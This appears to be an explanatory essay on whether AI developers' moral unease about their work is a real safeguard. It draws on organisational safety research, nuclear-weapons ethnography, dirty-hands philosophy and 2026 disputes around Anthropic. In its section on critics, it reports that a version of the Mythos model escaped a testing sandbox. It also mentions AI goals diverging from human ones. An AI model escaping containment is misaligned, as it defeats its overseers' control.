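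The organisational scholars Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe describe a related habit, "preoccupation with failure," in what they call high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers, nuclear power plants and firefighting crews, which perform consistently well despite many chances for disaster. In *Managing the Unexpected*, they advise managers to encourage people to report errors, to treat any lapse as a possible sign of weakness elsewhere, and to be wary of success, which makes people overconfident and less willing to hear opposing views. According to *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a summary of these ideas on the website of Finland's transport agency, Traficom, people in such organisations "assume that each day will be a bad day" but find that attitude hard to sustain.

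In *Chronic unease for safety in managers*, Fruhen, Flin and McLeod (2014) tried to define chronic unease more exactly. They found descriptions of it in only nine articles, from which they drew five components. The right-hand column below gives a hypothetical example of each at an AI company.

| Component | Meaning | Example at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimism | Expecting failures and other bad events | Assuming that the tests have missed a dangerous ability |
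| Propensity to worry | Reacting emotionally to possible failure | Lying awake over a handful of odd results |
| Vigilance | Staying alert to signals over long periods | Reading the hundredth test report as closely as the first |
| Requisite imagination | Anticipating what might go wrong | Working out how a criminal could combine two harmless features |
| Flexible thinking | Looking at a problem from many angles and questioning assumptions | Asking whether the test itself is faulty |

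Fruhen and Flin (2016), in *'Chronic unease' for safety in senior managers*, classify pessimism and worry as traits and the other three as cognitive abilities. They interviewed 27 senior managers in the energy sector and found that flexible thinking came up most often. The managers said their unease was good for safety, bad for business and for themselves, and both good and bad for their teams.

These findings support the idea that worried managers can be careful, but the evidence is thin. The managers described their own conduct, and the study did not compare their accident records with those of calmer colleagues. The sponsor of the research group's work on chronic unease in managers was a multinational oil and gas company that already encouraged its operational staff to feel "respectful unease". Practitioners have adopted the idea anyway. AIChE, the US professional body for chemical engineers,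 published an article recommending chronic unease to managers to develop a healthy preoccupation with failure.

Chronic unease is also different from moral unease. A manager on an oil rig can worry every day about an explosion without doubting that drilling for oil is right. Many uneasy AI developers worry that a particular model will fail and also wonder whether anyone should be building such models. The industrial research concerns only the first worry. A company could address that worry by improving its tests, but better tests would not answer the objection of an employee who thinks the whole project is a mistake.

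Flin thinks moderate unease is best, because managers with too little ignore warning signs, while too much anxiety impairs their decisions and their health. She bases this on a 1977 model of decision-making by Irving Janis and Leon Mann, in which people under extreme stress come close to panic, act impulsively and keep changing their minds. She says a manager who is that anxious may be unsuited to the job or lack knowledge and support, or the anxiety may be a strong sign that the risks are out of control and that carrying on could cause an accident.

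Flin's second explanation is awkward for the AI companies. Some of their employees have said publicly that they fear AI could kill everyone. If safety staff at a chemical plant voiced similar fears about their plant, an inspector would ask why it was still running rather than take their fears as proof of a healthy safety culture.

The energy study also concerned senior managers, and many of the behaviours that Fruhen links to their unease, such as setting goals, giving rewards and making safety a priority, require authority. A junior researcher can be vigilant, imagine failures, question assumptions and tell her manager what she has found, but she cannot move the launch date. Her unease can still serve as an early warning if someone with the power to stop work listens. Fruhen cautions that unease alone does not help even managers, and that it may make them less effective unless they turn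 it into useful action.

Weick and Sutcliffe's advice partly addresses this problem. They say that when trouble comes, an organisation should put whoever has the most relevant expertise in charge, with the power to act, instead of deciding by rank alone. An AI company that followed this advice might let the researcher halt the launch until someone explained the odd results. If the company encouraged worry but didn't give her that power, she would have to rely on persuasion, like the ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed.

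The comparison with industry fits chief executives better, since they can stop a launch. Flin suspects that chronic unease matters more for choosing people than for training them, which somewhat supports Anthropic's practice of questioning applicants about their conscience. If Flin is right, the board should ask candidates for chief executive the same questions. It should also expect whoever it appoints to face pressure to ignore their unease, because the energy managers found that theirs was bad for business.

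Dangerous industries also do not rely on attitudes alone. In 1989 a British Midland plane crashed at Kegworth in England after one engine caught fire and the pilots mistakenly shut down the working one. Flin recounts how Britain's aviation regulator concluded that airlines had to introduce training in skills such as teamwork and decision-making. Only a few scientific studies had examined whether the training worked, but the regulator did not let each airline decide based on its own unease.

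### If someone will build it anyway

Anthropic builds AI even though it believes AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history. It calls this a "calculated bet." It reasons that powerful AI is coming regardless, and that the world will be safer if developers who focus on safety are at the frontier than if they leave it to others. Anthropic says commercial success lets it do research on frontier models and influence policy and industry norms, so on this view selling Claude is part of the safety plan.

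Amodei's January essay defends the premise that AI is coming regardless. He argues that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company does not build it, "others will do so nearly as fast." Even if every company in the democratic world stopped, authoritarian countries would continue, and he cannot see how anyone could persuade them to stop. He does think democracies could slow down slightly by denying their rivals advanced chips and the equipment to make them, then using the resulting lead to build AI more carefully.

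The word "nearly" implies that a company which joins the race speeds it up a little. The effect may be larger if rivals hurry to keep pace. The company's extra care has to outweigh that harm, so the argument is harder to prove than it first appears. Its defenders have to show that the world is safer than it would have been without Anthropic, not just that Anthropic is more careful than its competitors.

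In an interview with Clark, the journalist Derek Thompson questioned why private companies should be in the race at all. He pointed out that Anthropic has compared AI to nuclear weapons several times, and that American law does not allow private companies to build those. Clark answered that AI is like a factory that makes cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons all at once, and that society has to work out how to govern such factories. This is a reasonable objection to treating all AI like a bomb. But it also means that society has more options than choosing between worried builders and careless ones, because a government could restrict what either kind is allowed to make.

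Clark and Amodei both accept that their fear is not a sufficient safeguard. In his speech, Clark urged the public to "force" companies to publish information about what people are anxious about, including AI systems whose goals differ from ours. Amodei's later essay calls for independent testing of the most powerful models and for a government power, modeled on aviation regulation, to block those that are too dangerous. Both seem to be claiming that worried builders are safer than unworried ones while stronger rules are missing.

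Even that claim holds only if worried builders behave differently from unworried ones. Clark recalls that he and Amodei were already "a little frightened" when they worked at OpenAI, years before his speech, and they have helped to build far more capable systems since. They can do so sincerely, since their bet requires them to keep building, but an outsider can infer very little from their fear alone about when they would stop. Amodei calls AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation struggles to restrain it at all. He was explaining why American policymakers had rejected even modest rules, but the same attraction can also influence a company whose leaders are frightened.

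Some apparent differences between worried companies and others should not count as evidence that unease is a safeguard. Speeches and essays require much less sacrifice than delaying a product. A detailed safety report does not set a company apart if its rivals publish equally good ones, and a large safety team makes a difference only if its findings change what the company trains or releases. Better evidence would be a company giving up something it wanted, for example by holding back a finished model while a rival sold a similar one, turning down a profitable contract, or giving an outside evaluator a permanent veto. Amodei says some companies have promised to pay a meaningful commercial cost to stop their models from helping bioterrorists. That would count if they paid it and less worried companies did not.

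### What the view predicts

If unease is a safeguard, uneasy companies should postpone training or releases over safety concerns more often than comparable rivals, even when competitors go ahead. They should also more often publish dangerous or embarrassing findings before a regulator or journalist makes them do so, and more often refuse customers, uses and investments that would make money but increase the risk.

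A fair comparison needs companies with similarly capable models and similar amounts to lose. A company with nothing ready to sell loses nothing by delaying, while one with the most powerful model may face more dangerous decisions and so have more chances to refuse. The comparison also needs a better measure of unease than public statements, because the heads of all three leading companies have signed the same warning. Anonymous staff surveys would help, as would records of how often employees objected to a launch and what happened next.

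If this view is right, a company's decisions should also become more cautious when its staff become more worried, before a new law or a rival's pause makes caution easier. If a company slows down only when its competitors do, its staff's unease is probably not the cause.

Companies can also be cautious for commercial reasons, since business customers may prefer a supplier with a reputation for care. A delay that a company announces and is praised for is therefore weaker evidence that moral unease influenced the decision than a delay that loses it customers, or one that outsiders learn about only years later.

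## The view that unease takes the place of constraints

Critics distrust the worry that AI companies express for different reasons. Some think the companies fake it for publicity. Others accept that it is sincere but say it has no effect on what the companies do. Still others think sincere worry does harm, because people who trust a worried company stop asking for rules that would bind it. Critics often switch between these claims, although each needs different evidence. For example, proof that employees are sincerely worried would refute the claim that the worry is fake, but not the claim that it does harm.

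### Fake worry and idle worry

In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House AI czar, accused Anthropic's Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that Anthropic was scaring people to get rules that suited it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei were not faking their fear. Critics cited in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) suspect that Anthropic and OpenAI hype their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour them over smaller rivals.

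Most of the evidence suggests that AI developers aren't faking their unease. Employees say the same things in private group chats that their leaders say in speeches. In *The Singularity Paradox*, Alberto points out that Jacob Coxon had never voiced his fears publicly before he resigned from Anthropic, and that he gave up the chance to be rich for a while longer. But a sincere belief can also be profitable, so the critics may be right about who benefits even if nobody is lying.

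The charge that worry has no effect on decisions has more support. TNW's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* compares Anthropic's warnings with its conduct in 2026. Amodei warned of a serious challenge to civilisation in January, and the company dropped a promise to pause on its own in February. In April a version of its Mythos model escaped a sandbox, a closed testing environment, and in June the White House used national security powers to force two of its models offline. Only the dropped promise was a decision by Anthropic to be less cautious, so the list is weaker evidence than it looks. Olson, in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, calls it circular logic to pursue a technology that one believes could kill a lot of people, and adds that commercial motives also drive the company.

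These critics show that Anthropic advanced despite its worry, but they don't show that a calm company in its position would also have advanced. If worry changed nothing, it would at least be harmless.

### How worry could stand in for a rule

The claim that worry does harm is more serious, because it can be true even if no one is lying and it implies that the public might be safer if the companies seemed less conscientious. Substitution is a short name for worry taking the place of a constraint.

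Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, made a version of this argument in a debate that Albergotti describes. He agreed that Anthropic's employees are genuinely concerned, but accused the company of "tractability washing," or making a problem that may be unsolvable look manageable. He argued that if even the people who fear AI are building it, everyone else can feel entitled to build it too. His opponent, the YouTuber Rob Miles, thought Anthropic was well placed to work on safety, but agreed that it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence.

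Unease can take the place of constraints when employees trust a leader who expresses it. Suppose the researcher with the odd test results works for a chief executive who says he loses sleep over AI. She may assume that he will take her results as seriously as she does, so she tells her manager and does nothing more. If the chief executive joked about the risks, she might ask for a written rule or an outside evaluator who could stop the launch. Her trust may be justified this time, but the company will still have no rule for later cases.

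The Week's *Anthropic*, a late-2026 round-up of press comment, gives an example of this trust. A former employee told The Washington Post that many staff believe they are building AI to benefit all of humanity, and therefore think it is "responsible" for the company to acquire more power. Anxiety inside a company can also reassure outsiders, as it did Roose at Anthropic. But many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had lost their trust by late November 2026.

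Speaking up can also feel like taking action. A researcher who tells a launch meeting that she is worried has done something difficult, and her colleagues may thank her for it. She may feel relieved even though the launch goes ahead. A leader can get the same relief from a candid speech. This relief removes some of the pressure on the company to change, even though it has adopted no new rule. Moral licensing, the proposed effect by which showing oneself to be good makes a later questionable act easier, would make the problem worse. But talking can increase the pressure if people learn that enough of their colleagues agree with them to make a demand together.

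Finally, a worry that everyone shares can become an ordinary part of the job. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson studied this kind of adjustment among nuclear weapons designers.

### Settling doubts at Livermore

Gusterson moved to Livermore, California, in 1987. He recalls in the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* that the town had one of America's two laboratories for designing nuclear weapons, and that he wanted to understand its scientists' culture. He had been an anti-nuclear activist who feared dying in a nuclear war. According to MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture*, his views began to soften when he debated a Livermore scientist at a high school and saw how passionately the man believed in his work.

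In *Nuclear Rites* (1996), Gusterson reported that the scientists did not fear the weapons they made. Three-quarters of them were active Christians, and a surprising number were liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War. The publisher, University of California Press, describes many of them as deeply convinced that their work was moral. But Donald King, an administrator who quit and joined the anti-nuclear movement, thought most employees had never considered much whether the work was right. Gusterson quotes him, in a passage reproduced by the Los Alamos Study Group, as saying that they joined because they needed work and the pay was good. Both descriptions could be true of the same person, if he arrived without a firm opinion and became convinced on the job.

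Gusterson thought that training at the laboratory changed scientists' beliefs and vocabulary, and also shaped "their fears, their joys, and their excitements" to serve nuclear deterrence. MIT Technology Review describes two parts of this process, secrecy and nuclear testing. Rules and customs prevented scientists from discussing their work with outsiders, including their spouses. One wife learned what her husband was working on only when she sat in on his interview with Gusterson. This secrecy would have kept the scientists from hearing many objections. Nuclear tests served as rites of passage. Overcoming the huge technical obstacles in each test strengthened the scientists' shared belief that competent people could control the weapons. They extended this confidence to the political and military system of deterrence, although an explosion in the desert could not show that deterrence would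 work.

Safety evaluations could have a similar effect at an AI company. A team that spends months looking for ways to make a model misbehave, and fixes the problems it finds, has reason for some confidence in that model. Its members may also become more confident that the company can control the next model, or that the AI race is manageable, without having tested either belief.

The comparison is limited because Livermore's scientists did not fear their weapons, while many AI developers often talk about their fear of AI. The scientists' clear consciences also did not prevent restrictions on their work. When MIT News wrote about the book in 1996, a nuclear test ban was approaching, and it had split the laboratory between older scientists who still wanted to explode bombs and younger ones who thought they could simulate some parts of a test.

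Scientists also sometimes objected when a project conflicted with the reasons they gave for their work. American Scientist's *An Ethical Evolution* describes Bridger's argument that scientists balked at Ronald Reagan's plan for a missile shield in the 1980s because it undermined deterrence, which they had used for decades to justify their defence work. AI developers who justify their work by saying that careful people should lead the field likewise have a reason to object when their company is careless.

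### Staying ahead as a duty

People who think they are the most careful builders of AI may conclude that they have a duty to stay ahead of everyone else. Shaya Zarkesh came to worry about this while working at Anthropic. He joined in October 2024, later led a research infrastructure team, and quit in late summer 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the company made the world better off. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), published on 26 November and updated on 1 December, explains how a sincere belief in one's own good intentions can weaken the case for accepting limits.

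He believes Anthropic's founders were sincere, that the company selects for altruism and that Amodei cares deeply about the world. He praises its alignment research, its transparency, its work with politicians on regulation and its efforts to make people aware of AI's risks. He also says it has made real sacrifices without waiting for its rivals, by giving outside evaluators a place inside the company, delaying its next big training run and moving many researchers from improving its models to safety.

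Zarkesh's criticism starts from the same good intentions. He argues that if Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, altruists have a strong reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to justify compromising on safety to keep up. He was disturbed by how strong the case had to be before Anthropic would risk falling behind. In his account, the company was at first unsure whether to work on making AI more capable at all. It then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up. Eventually it came to welcome progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors.

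The belief also gives Anthropic a reason to think badly of its competitors. The company argues for pushing ahead largely on the grounds that it cannot trust others to lead, so a more charitable view of OpenAI would make its own speed harder to justify. Zarkesh says employees feel this personally, because those who see themselves as altruists find it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful. A low opinion of rivals and fear of what they might build relieve that unease. Zarkesh did not realise how much motivated reasoning he had done himself until he left.

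This reasoning could prevent constraints as well as weaken them. Zarkesh thinks the companies will have to trust one another to slow AI down, because even outside evaluators will leave some matters to judgment. He welcomed OpenAI's decision to publish its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well the models predict text, as a step towards a shared way to set the pace. He conceded that these figures are only a rough guide to how much harm a model can do, and that OpenAI may have chosen them because they favour it. But almost any scheme will face reasonable objections, and a company that believes it must stay ahead may be unable to tell its good objections from its self-interested ones.

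Zarkesh says Anthropic has sped up the race, helped China through distillation (training a model on the outputs of another) and made cooperation harder by being too hostile to its competitors and to China. But his letter is one person's account, and he formed some of these views during three months of conversations, some of them with employees of rival companies, who have their own biases. According to ITHome's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, a Chinese report on the letter, he urged his former colleagues to talk to others in the industry, as he had. He also admitted that he had been too prejudiced against Sam Altman.

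Other AI companies reason as Anthropic does. Alberto writes that people founded OpenAI to stop DeepMind from winning, Anthropic to stop OpenAI, and xAI to stop Anthropic. If each company thinks it is the careful one, most of them must be wrong, and each has an excuse to refuse any limit that might help its rivals.

### Good people in a reckless company

A company can act irresponsibly even if everyone who works there is responsible. Suppose it can race ahead, with some chance of destroying the world, or slow down and probably go bankrupt. Its shares would be worthless after either bankruptcy or the end of the world, so if it aimed only to make money, it would have no reason to prefer bankruptcy.

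A company's employees might all prefer to slow down and still fail to make it happen. The company may tend to hire people who are too shy to object. If some employees refuse to go along, it can replace them one at a time, although it couldn't replace them all at once. It may also divide up information so that few people understand the whole risk. Nobody has to plan any of this. For example, a safety team may get too little money, and its members may leave on their own. The argument shows that decent staff don't guarantee a decent company, but not how often AI companies override what their staff want. It bears on whether unease takes the place of constraints because a visitor who meets kind, anxious researchers may trust the company they work for.

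Some of Anthropic's critics go further and tell its employees to regard the company as untrustworthy unless its governance changes. They say that its promises have weakened over time and that its board may be unable to resist investors. They also argue that if Anthropic's leaders were only learning from experience, they would sometimes become stricter and sometimes looser, but they kept moving towards what competition demanded. This is some evidence of pressure, but a company that made its first promises before it understood the problem might honestly loosen several of them. The sacrifices that Zarkesh praises, which came after these critics wrote, are also evidence against their argument.

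The critics suggest that employees write down in advance what evidence would make them leave. Even employees who trust the company could benefit, because they would find it harder to explain away a warning sign they had already agreed to take seriously.

### Who sets the price of guilt

Philosophers have long debated whether guilt can make up for doing something wrong in a good cause. They call this the problem of dirty hands. The political theorist Michael Walzer adapted the name from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*. Walzer (1973) argues in *Political Action* that an act can be right on the whole and still leave the person who does it guilty of a moral wrong. In his main example, a politician who believes torture is always wrong orders the torture of a captured rebel who probably knows where bombs will soon go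 off in apartment buildings. Walzer says the politician's willingness to admit and bear his guilt is the only evidence he can offer that he is a good man.

Part of Walzer's argument supports those who trust worried AI developers. He describes a candidate who can win an important election only by making a deal with a dishonest ward boss, and says we want this candidate to make the deal "precisely because he has scruples about it." Anthropic makes a similar argument for having worried people build AI.

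But Walzer does not think feeling guilty is enough. He compares two ideas of what should happen to someone with dirty hands. The first is from the sociologist Max Weber, whose ideal political leader knowingly does wrong to do good, then suffers inwardly for the rest of his life. Walzer values this leader's self-awareness, but objects that nobody else can know how much he suffers, because he "himself fixes the price he pays." People suspect such leaders of hypocrisy, and are sometimes right. Walzer also objects that the only limit on the wrongs Weber's leader commits is how much suffering he can bear, when the limit should depend on how much everyone else can bear.

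Walzer prefers an idea he finds in *The Just Assassins*, a play by Albert Camus about Russian terrorists who kill for their cause and then accept execution. He thinks the play exaggerates a sensible principle: as in civil disobedience, people who break a moral rule for good reasons should accept a punishment or do penance. This forces everyone to consider exactly what the wrong was and what penalty would fit it. Walzer admits there is usually no authority to punish politicians in this way.

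An AI executive who says he lies awake at night and then carries on is like Weber's leader. A company's founders would be more like Camus's assassins if they agreed in advance to forfeit their shares if an outside body found that the company had broken a safety promise. But nobody could collect a penalty after a catastrophe that killed everyone, so for the worst dangers a constraint has to prevent the act instead of punishing it.

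Many developers would also deny that their hands are dirty, because they think they are taking a justified risk. Walzer's example of a firing squad helps to test how seriously people hold a moral objection. Some members of the squad get rifles loaded with blanks, so that no member knows whether he is an executioner. Walzer is glad if this comforts soldiers who think the execution is right. But if a soldier believes that the victim is innocent and still takes comfort from the blanks, his belief is not morally serious. The same could be true of a developer who thinks the work is wrong but feels better because thousands of others are doing it too.

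In *Dirty Hands and Suffering*, Tillyris disputes the idea that a good politician with dirty hands must suffer, and describes one who calmly accepts the dirt and even indulges in it. On that view, anguish is a poor sign of a good leader, and an executive's display of it should impress the public even less.

### Worriers who bind themselves

Defenders of the worried companies reply that sincere worriers have limited their own power and asked governments to limit it further. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described in 2023 how Anthropic's founders were giving up control of the company's board to outside experts, who would have only a limited financial interest in its success. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, signed an open letter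 in which they asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The letter is evidence against the claim that worried staff stop asking for checks.

Amodei himself replied in October 2026 to Nathan Calvin, a critic who scrutinises AI companies on safety grounds. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Amodei listed safety steps Anthropic had taken in the past year that he said had cost it commercially. It had helped to pass SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and argued for a stronger version when regulation was very unpopular. It had also put strict bioweapons safeguards on its models, delayed Mythos and refused to sell to companies based in China. He described the company's strategy as a "race to the top," in which it raises standards across the industry by showing that responsible development is possible. He said this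 works much better from the frontier.

Calvin's own list included deals for $500 billion of computing power, a compliance framework with no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses its models internally, and a comment that "you can't do safety from second place." Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility and conceded that Anthropic could have handled the comment better. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic gave up a lot in Amodei's examples, but thinks that in several of them other considerations compelled it to act as it did.

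Of these examples, the state law binds Anthropic most firmly. A board that answers to outsiders can bind it too, if its members have enough information and are willing to use their power. Safeguards and delays can make the world safer, but the company can usually reverse them on its own, so they do less to address the fear that its unease is taking the place of constraints.

Even a company's request for a law can weaken constraints. Calvin's list also included a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. It would have replaced significant parts of state law with federal rules and, in his view, made it very hard for the executive branch to block a dangerous model. Mowshowitz thought the draft was not clearly better than no bill. If lawmakers accepted such a bill because they trusted the motives of the company that wrote it, the company's unease would have helped to replace strong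 rules with weaker ones. Anthropic has since asked for more. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz describes a later essay in which Amodei listed five things AI legislation should include and the steps Anthropic had already taken towards them.

### Telling substitution from coincidence

Companies can be worried and rules can be weak without one causing the other. A government may leave AI alone because it dislikes regulation or wants to stay ahead of China. Sacks thought the fear expressed by Anthropic's leaders was a trick, so trust in that fear cannot have made him lenient toward the company.

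An experiment could test substitution directly. Researchers could give all participants the same description of a company and its latest test results, tell a random half that the chief executive is frightened, and then ask everyone which rules they would demand. If substitution occurs, those told about the fear should demand fewer rules. But they might demand more, because an expert's fear is also a reason to think the danger is real.

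Evidence from real decisions would be more convincing. Records of launch meetings could show whether employees withdrew requests for an outside review after a leader said he shared their concern. The view would also gain support if a lawmaker dropped a provision from a bill and gave a company's evident conscience as the reason. Evidence against the view would include worried companies accepting more outside vetoes than unworried companies with equally capable models, or staff demanding the same checks however much they trusted their leaders.

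In late 2026, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI trusted their executives less and demanded more limits, as one would expect if trust had been holding those demands back. But the models had also become more alarming, which could have caused both changes. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to compare teams that had seen equally worrying results but trusted their leaders to different degrees.

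## The view that unease is a poor guide to decisions

Some people think companies should give little weight to how their staff feel and base decisions on estimated consequences. These include whom a decision would help or harm, by how much, and how likely each result is. People who hold this view distrust unease because it can be strong when the expected harm is small and weak when it is large. They can still be morally serious, and some want strict rules.

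### Feelings and the size of a harm

A harm troubles people more when they can picture it, when it is new, and when they would help cause it. A researcher who reads a conversation in which her model bullies a lonely teenager may think about it for weeks. A chart showing a slight rise in wrong answers about medicines may not bother her, although the extra errors could injure hundreds of people. Her feelings can also fade while the danger stays the same, for example if she suffers from ethical fatigue.

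Scope insensitivity means that people's feelings about a problem, or the amount they would pay to solve it, do not grow in proportion to its size. In the best-known example, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (*Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, 1992) asked shoppers at two malls what they would pay to stop migratory waterfowl from dying in ponds of waste oil. Three groups were told that the plan would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. The average answers usually quoted are $80, $78 and $88, so the third group offered only 10 percent more than the first to save a hundred times as many birds.

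One explanation is that all three groups pictured much the same thing, perhaps a single oil-covered bird, and named a sum that matched how bad it made them feel. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch proposed that people who answer such surveys are paying for the "moral satisfaction" of contributing. If that is right, someone who lets unease guide a decision may stop once the feeling has gone, however much of the problem remains.

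Economists have criticised this evidence. Exxon paid for the bird study after its tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, because it expected officials to use a similar survey to price the damage. Kevin Boyle, one of the researchers, says that Exxon did not influence their choice of topics or methods. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, blames poor surveys rather than a basic flaw in how people think. For instance, respondents may doubt that a plan will work, or assume that a plan to save two endangered species in a habitat will also save the other three that live there. Carson, who had worked on Alaska's survey of the spill, counted more than 30 tests that asked separate groups about different sizes of a problem. He also re-examined Kahneman's claim that people in Toronto would pay only slightly more to protect fish in all of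 Ontario's lakes than in one small area. Kahneman's own graph showed a difference of about 50 percent.

Another weakness of the bird questionnaires was that they also described the deaths as a share of the whole bird population, and even 200,000 deaths was only about 2 percent. Someone who cared about the survival of the population could reasonably have seen little difference between the three plans. A reader commenting on *Scope insensitivity*, a forum post about the effect, adds that a small number of saved birds may quickly breed until they fill the available habitat, so the value of saving birds need not rise in proportion to the number saved.

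Economists still use such surveys widely, and they still argue about how much more people should pay for a larger benefit. *On the adequacy of scope test results* (Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, 2016) replied to Desvousges and two co-authors more than 20 years after the bird study. Carson's defence only partly answers the case against relying on unease, because he says the usual test shows only whether people will pay more for a larger benefit, not whether they will pay enough more. A worry that grows by half when the danger grows a hundredfold is still a bad measure of the danger.

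Kahneman thought earlier researchers had missed the effect because they asked the same people about several sizes of problem. This suggests that people judge problems better when they can compare them. A launch meeting that discusses one alarming project alone resembles the bird survey. If the meeting considered several projects together, its members might notice which could hurt the most people.

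### Keeping one's own hands clean

Unease can also be more about the person who feels it than about the people a decision affects. The researcher might expect her company to release a risky model whatever she does, but be able to make it somewhat safer by staying on the project. If she moves to another team to avoid taking part in the release, she may feel better but leave the model's users worse off. A critic could accuse her of moral self-indulgence, which means caring more about her own moral purity than about the people she could help.

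Utilitarians, who judge an act by how much good its consequences do overall, may accuse someone of moral self-indulgence if he refuses to do something distasteful and the refusal leads to a worse result. Bernard Williams examined this charge in his essay "Utilitarianism and Moral Self-Indulgence" (1976). He agreed that moral self-indulgence is a fault, but denied that everyone who refuses is guilty of it. Someone who acts out of generosity or loyalty is thinking about other people, even if a utilitarian would have chosen differently. He is self-indulgent only if his real concern is to keep seeing himself as generous or loyal.

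Williams defended integrity in a similar way. He thought a person with integrity is moved by what he cares about most deeply, not by integrity itself, and need not think about his integrity as he acts. The critic is right about the researcher if she refuses to sign a misleading safety report because she likes to think of herself as someone who refuses, but not if she refuses because the report would deceive the people who rely on it. By the same test, an executive who prides himself on making hard choices can be as self-indulgent as an employee who prides herself on avoiding wrongdoing.

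If a transfer would end the researcher's unease even though the model stayed the same, the unease was probably about her own part in the project. But Williams's defence concerns only her motives. She could refuse out of real concern for the users and still leave them worse off, so someone who cares only about consequences can stop criticising her motives and still object to her refusal.

### The victims of caution

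A company that delays a model also delays whatever good the model would have done. Suppose a model will lead to a treatment that saves 1,000 lives a year. If holding the model back for three months delays the treatment by three months, about 250 people die whom it would have saved, and nobody will know who they were. If the company releases the model on time and a criminal uses it to poison someone, reporters will name the victim and the staff will remember who approved the launch. People who try to avoid guilt therefore have more reason to prevent deaths from misuse than deaths from delay, even when deaths from delay are far more common.

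This argument is easy to overstate. A three-month delay to a model may not delay treatment for patients at all if clinical trials are the limiting step. The company could also give medical researchers early access while keeping the model from the public. A delay usually postpones a benefit, whereas a large enough disaster could permanently destroy it. Still, a decision about release should take into account the harm from waiting as well as the harm from releasing the model.

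### A worked example

A company has to decide which of two projects should get most of its safety team's time. One imitates the voices of dead relatives for grieving families, and the other is a routine update to a feature that gives health advice. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Voice imitation | Health-advice update |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who feel uneasy, out of 100 | 60 | 5 |
| Users in the first year | 20,000 | 30 million |
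| Chance of serious harm to each user | 1 in 500 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected number of people seriously harmed | 40 | 300 |

Voice imitation is 200 times as dangerous per user as the health update, and it is strange and easy to picture, so it troubles far more of the staff. But the health update has 1,500 times as many users, so its expected harm is 7.5 times as great. If the safety team set its priorities by how uneasy the staff felt, it would spend most of its time on the smaller problem.

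These numbers are not yet enough to decide whether to release either product. If the update also leads 1,000 people to see a doctor in time to avoid serious harm, it prevents more harm than it causes, and cancelling it would be a mistake. A safeguard that halved the update's errors would spare another 150 people. But if the true error rate is ten times higher than the company thinks, the update will seriously harm 3,000 people and the company should not release it. The decision therefore depends on the estimated error rate, which the five uneasy employees may have good reason to doubt.

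### Who makes this case about AI

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House AI czar, made his charge of "fear-mongering" in reply to a post in which Clark shared the text of his speech. He also called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was making one claim about Anthropic's motives and another about the harm caution does, and only the second bears on whether unease is a poor guide. To support it, he would have to show how much the state laws harm start-ups and compare that with the harm they prevent, which he did not attempt in his short post.

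The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas. He had not asked anyone to make decisions out of fear. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* quotes a passage of his text saying that people can understand AI only by acknowledging it as real and "mastering our own fears."

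Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, objects to the predictions behind the fear. In September 2026, the journalist Ezra Klein asked him about an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning AI scientist, that there is a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI causing societal collapse. Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, reports that Huang called the figure "not grounded on science" and said that such predictions could do harm, for example by scaring young people away from college. He had made a similar argument in January. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang criticises the 'AI 'doomer narrative'* quotes him as saying that constant talk of doom discourages people from investing in AI that would be safer and more useful, though he granted that the pessimists say "a lot of very sensible things."

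Huang dismisses the fear but accepts some firm limits. Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*, reports that he told Klein companies should not release products before they are ready, and that he supported outside safety auditors. He said that Nvidia puts about 80 percent of its effort into checking its designs and 20 percent into making them, while most AI companies put 80 percent into capability. He thought a company that could not contain its experiments at all would have to shut down. He would mostly enforce existing laws rather than write new ones for AI. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* reports his remark that he opposes "the distraction" and not regulation.

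Others take the dangers of AI seriously but distrust the unease of Anthropic's staff. In an online forum, someone who had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, argued that it had sometimes been good that Anthropic's employees put little pressure on its leaders. He thought that people in AI safety often hold strong but rather arbitrary opinions about what would be very bad to do. His main example was Anthropic's decision to advance AI capabilities. He thought this decision was probably good for the world, and more resistance from staff might have prevented it. But he also thought that the leaders had either misled people about this plan or been careless in predicting their own behaviour.

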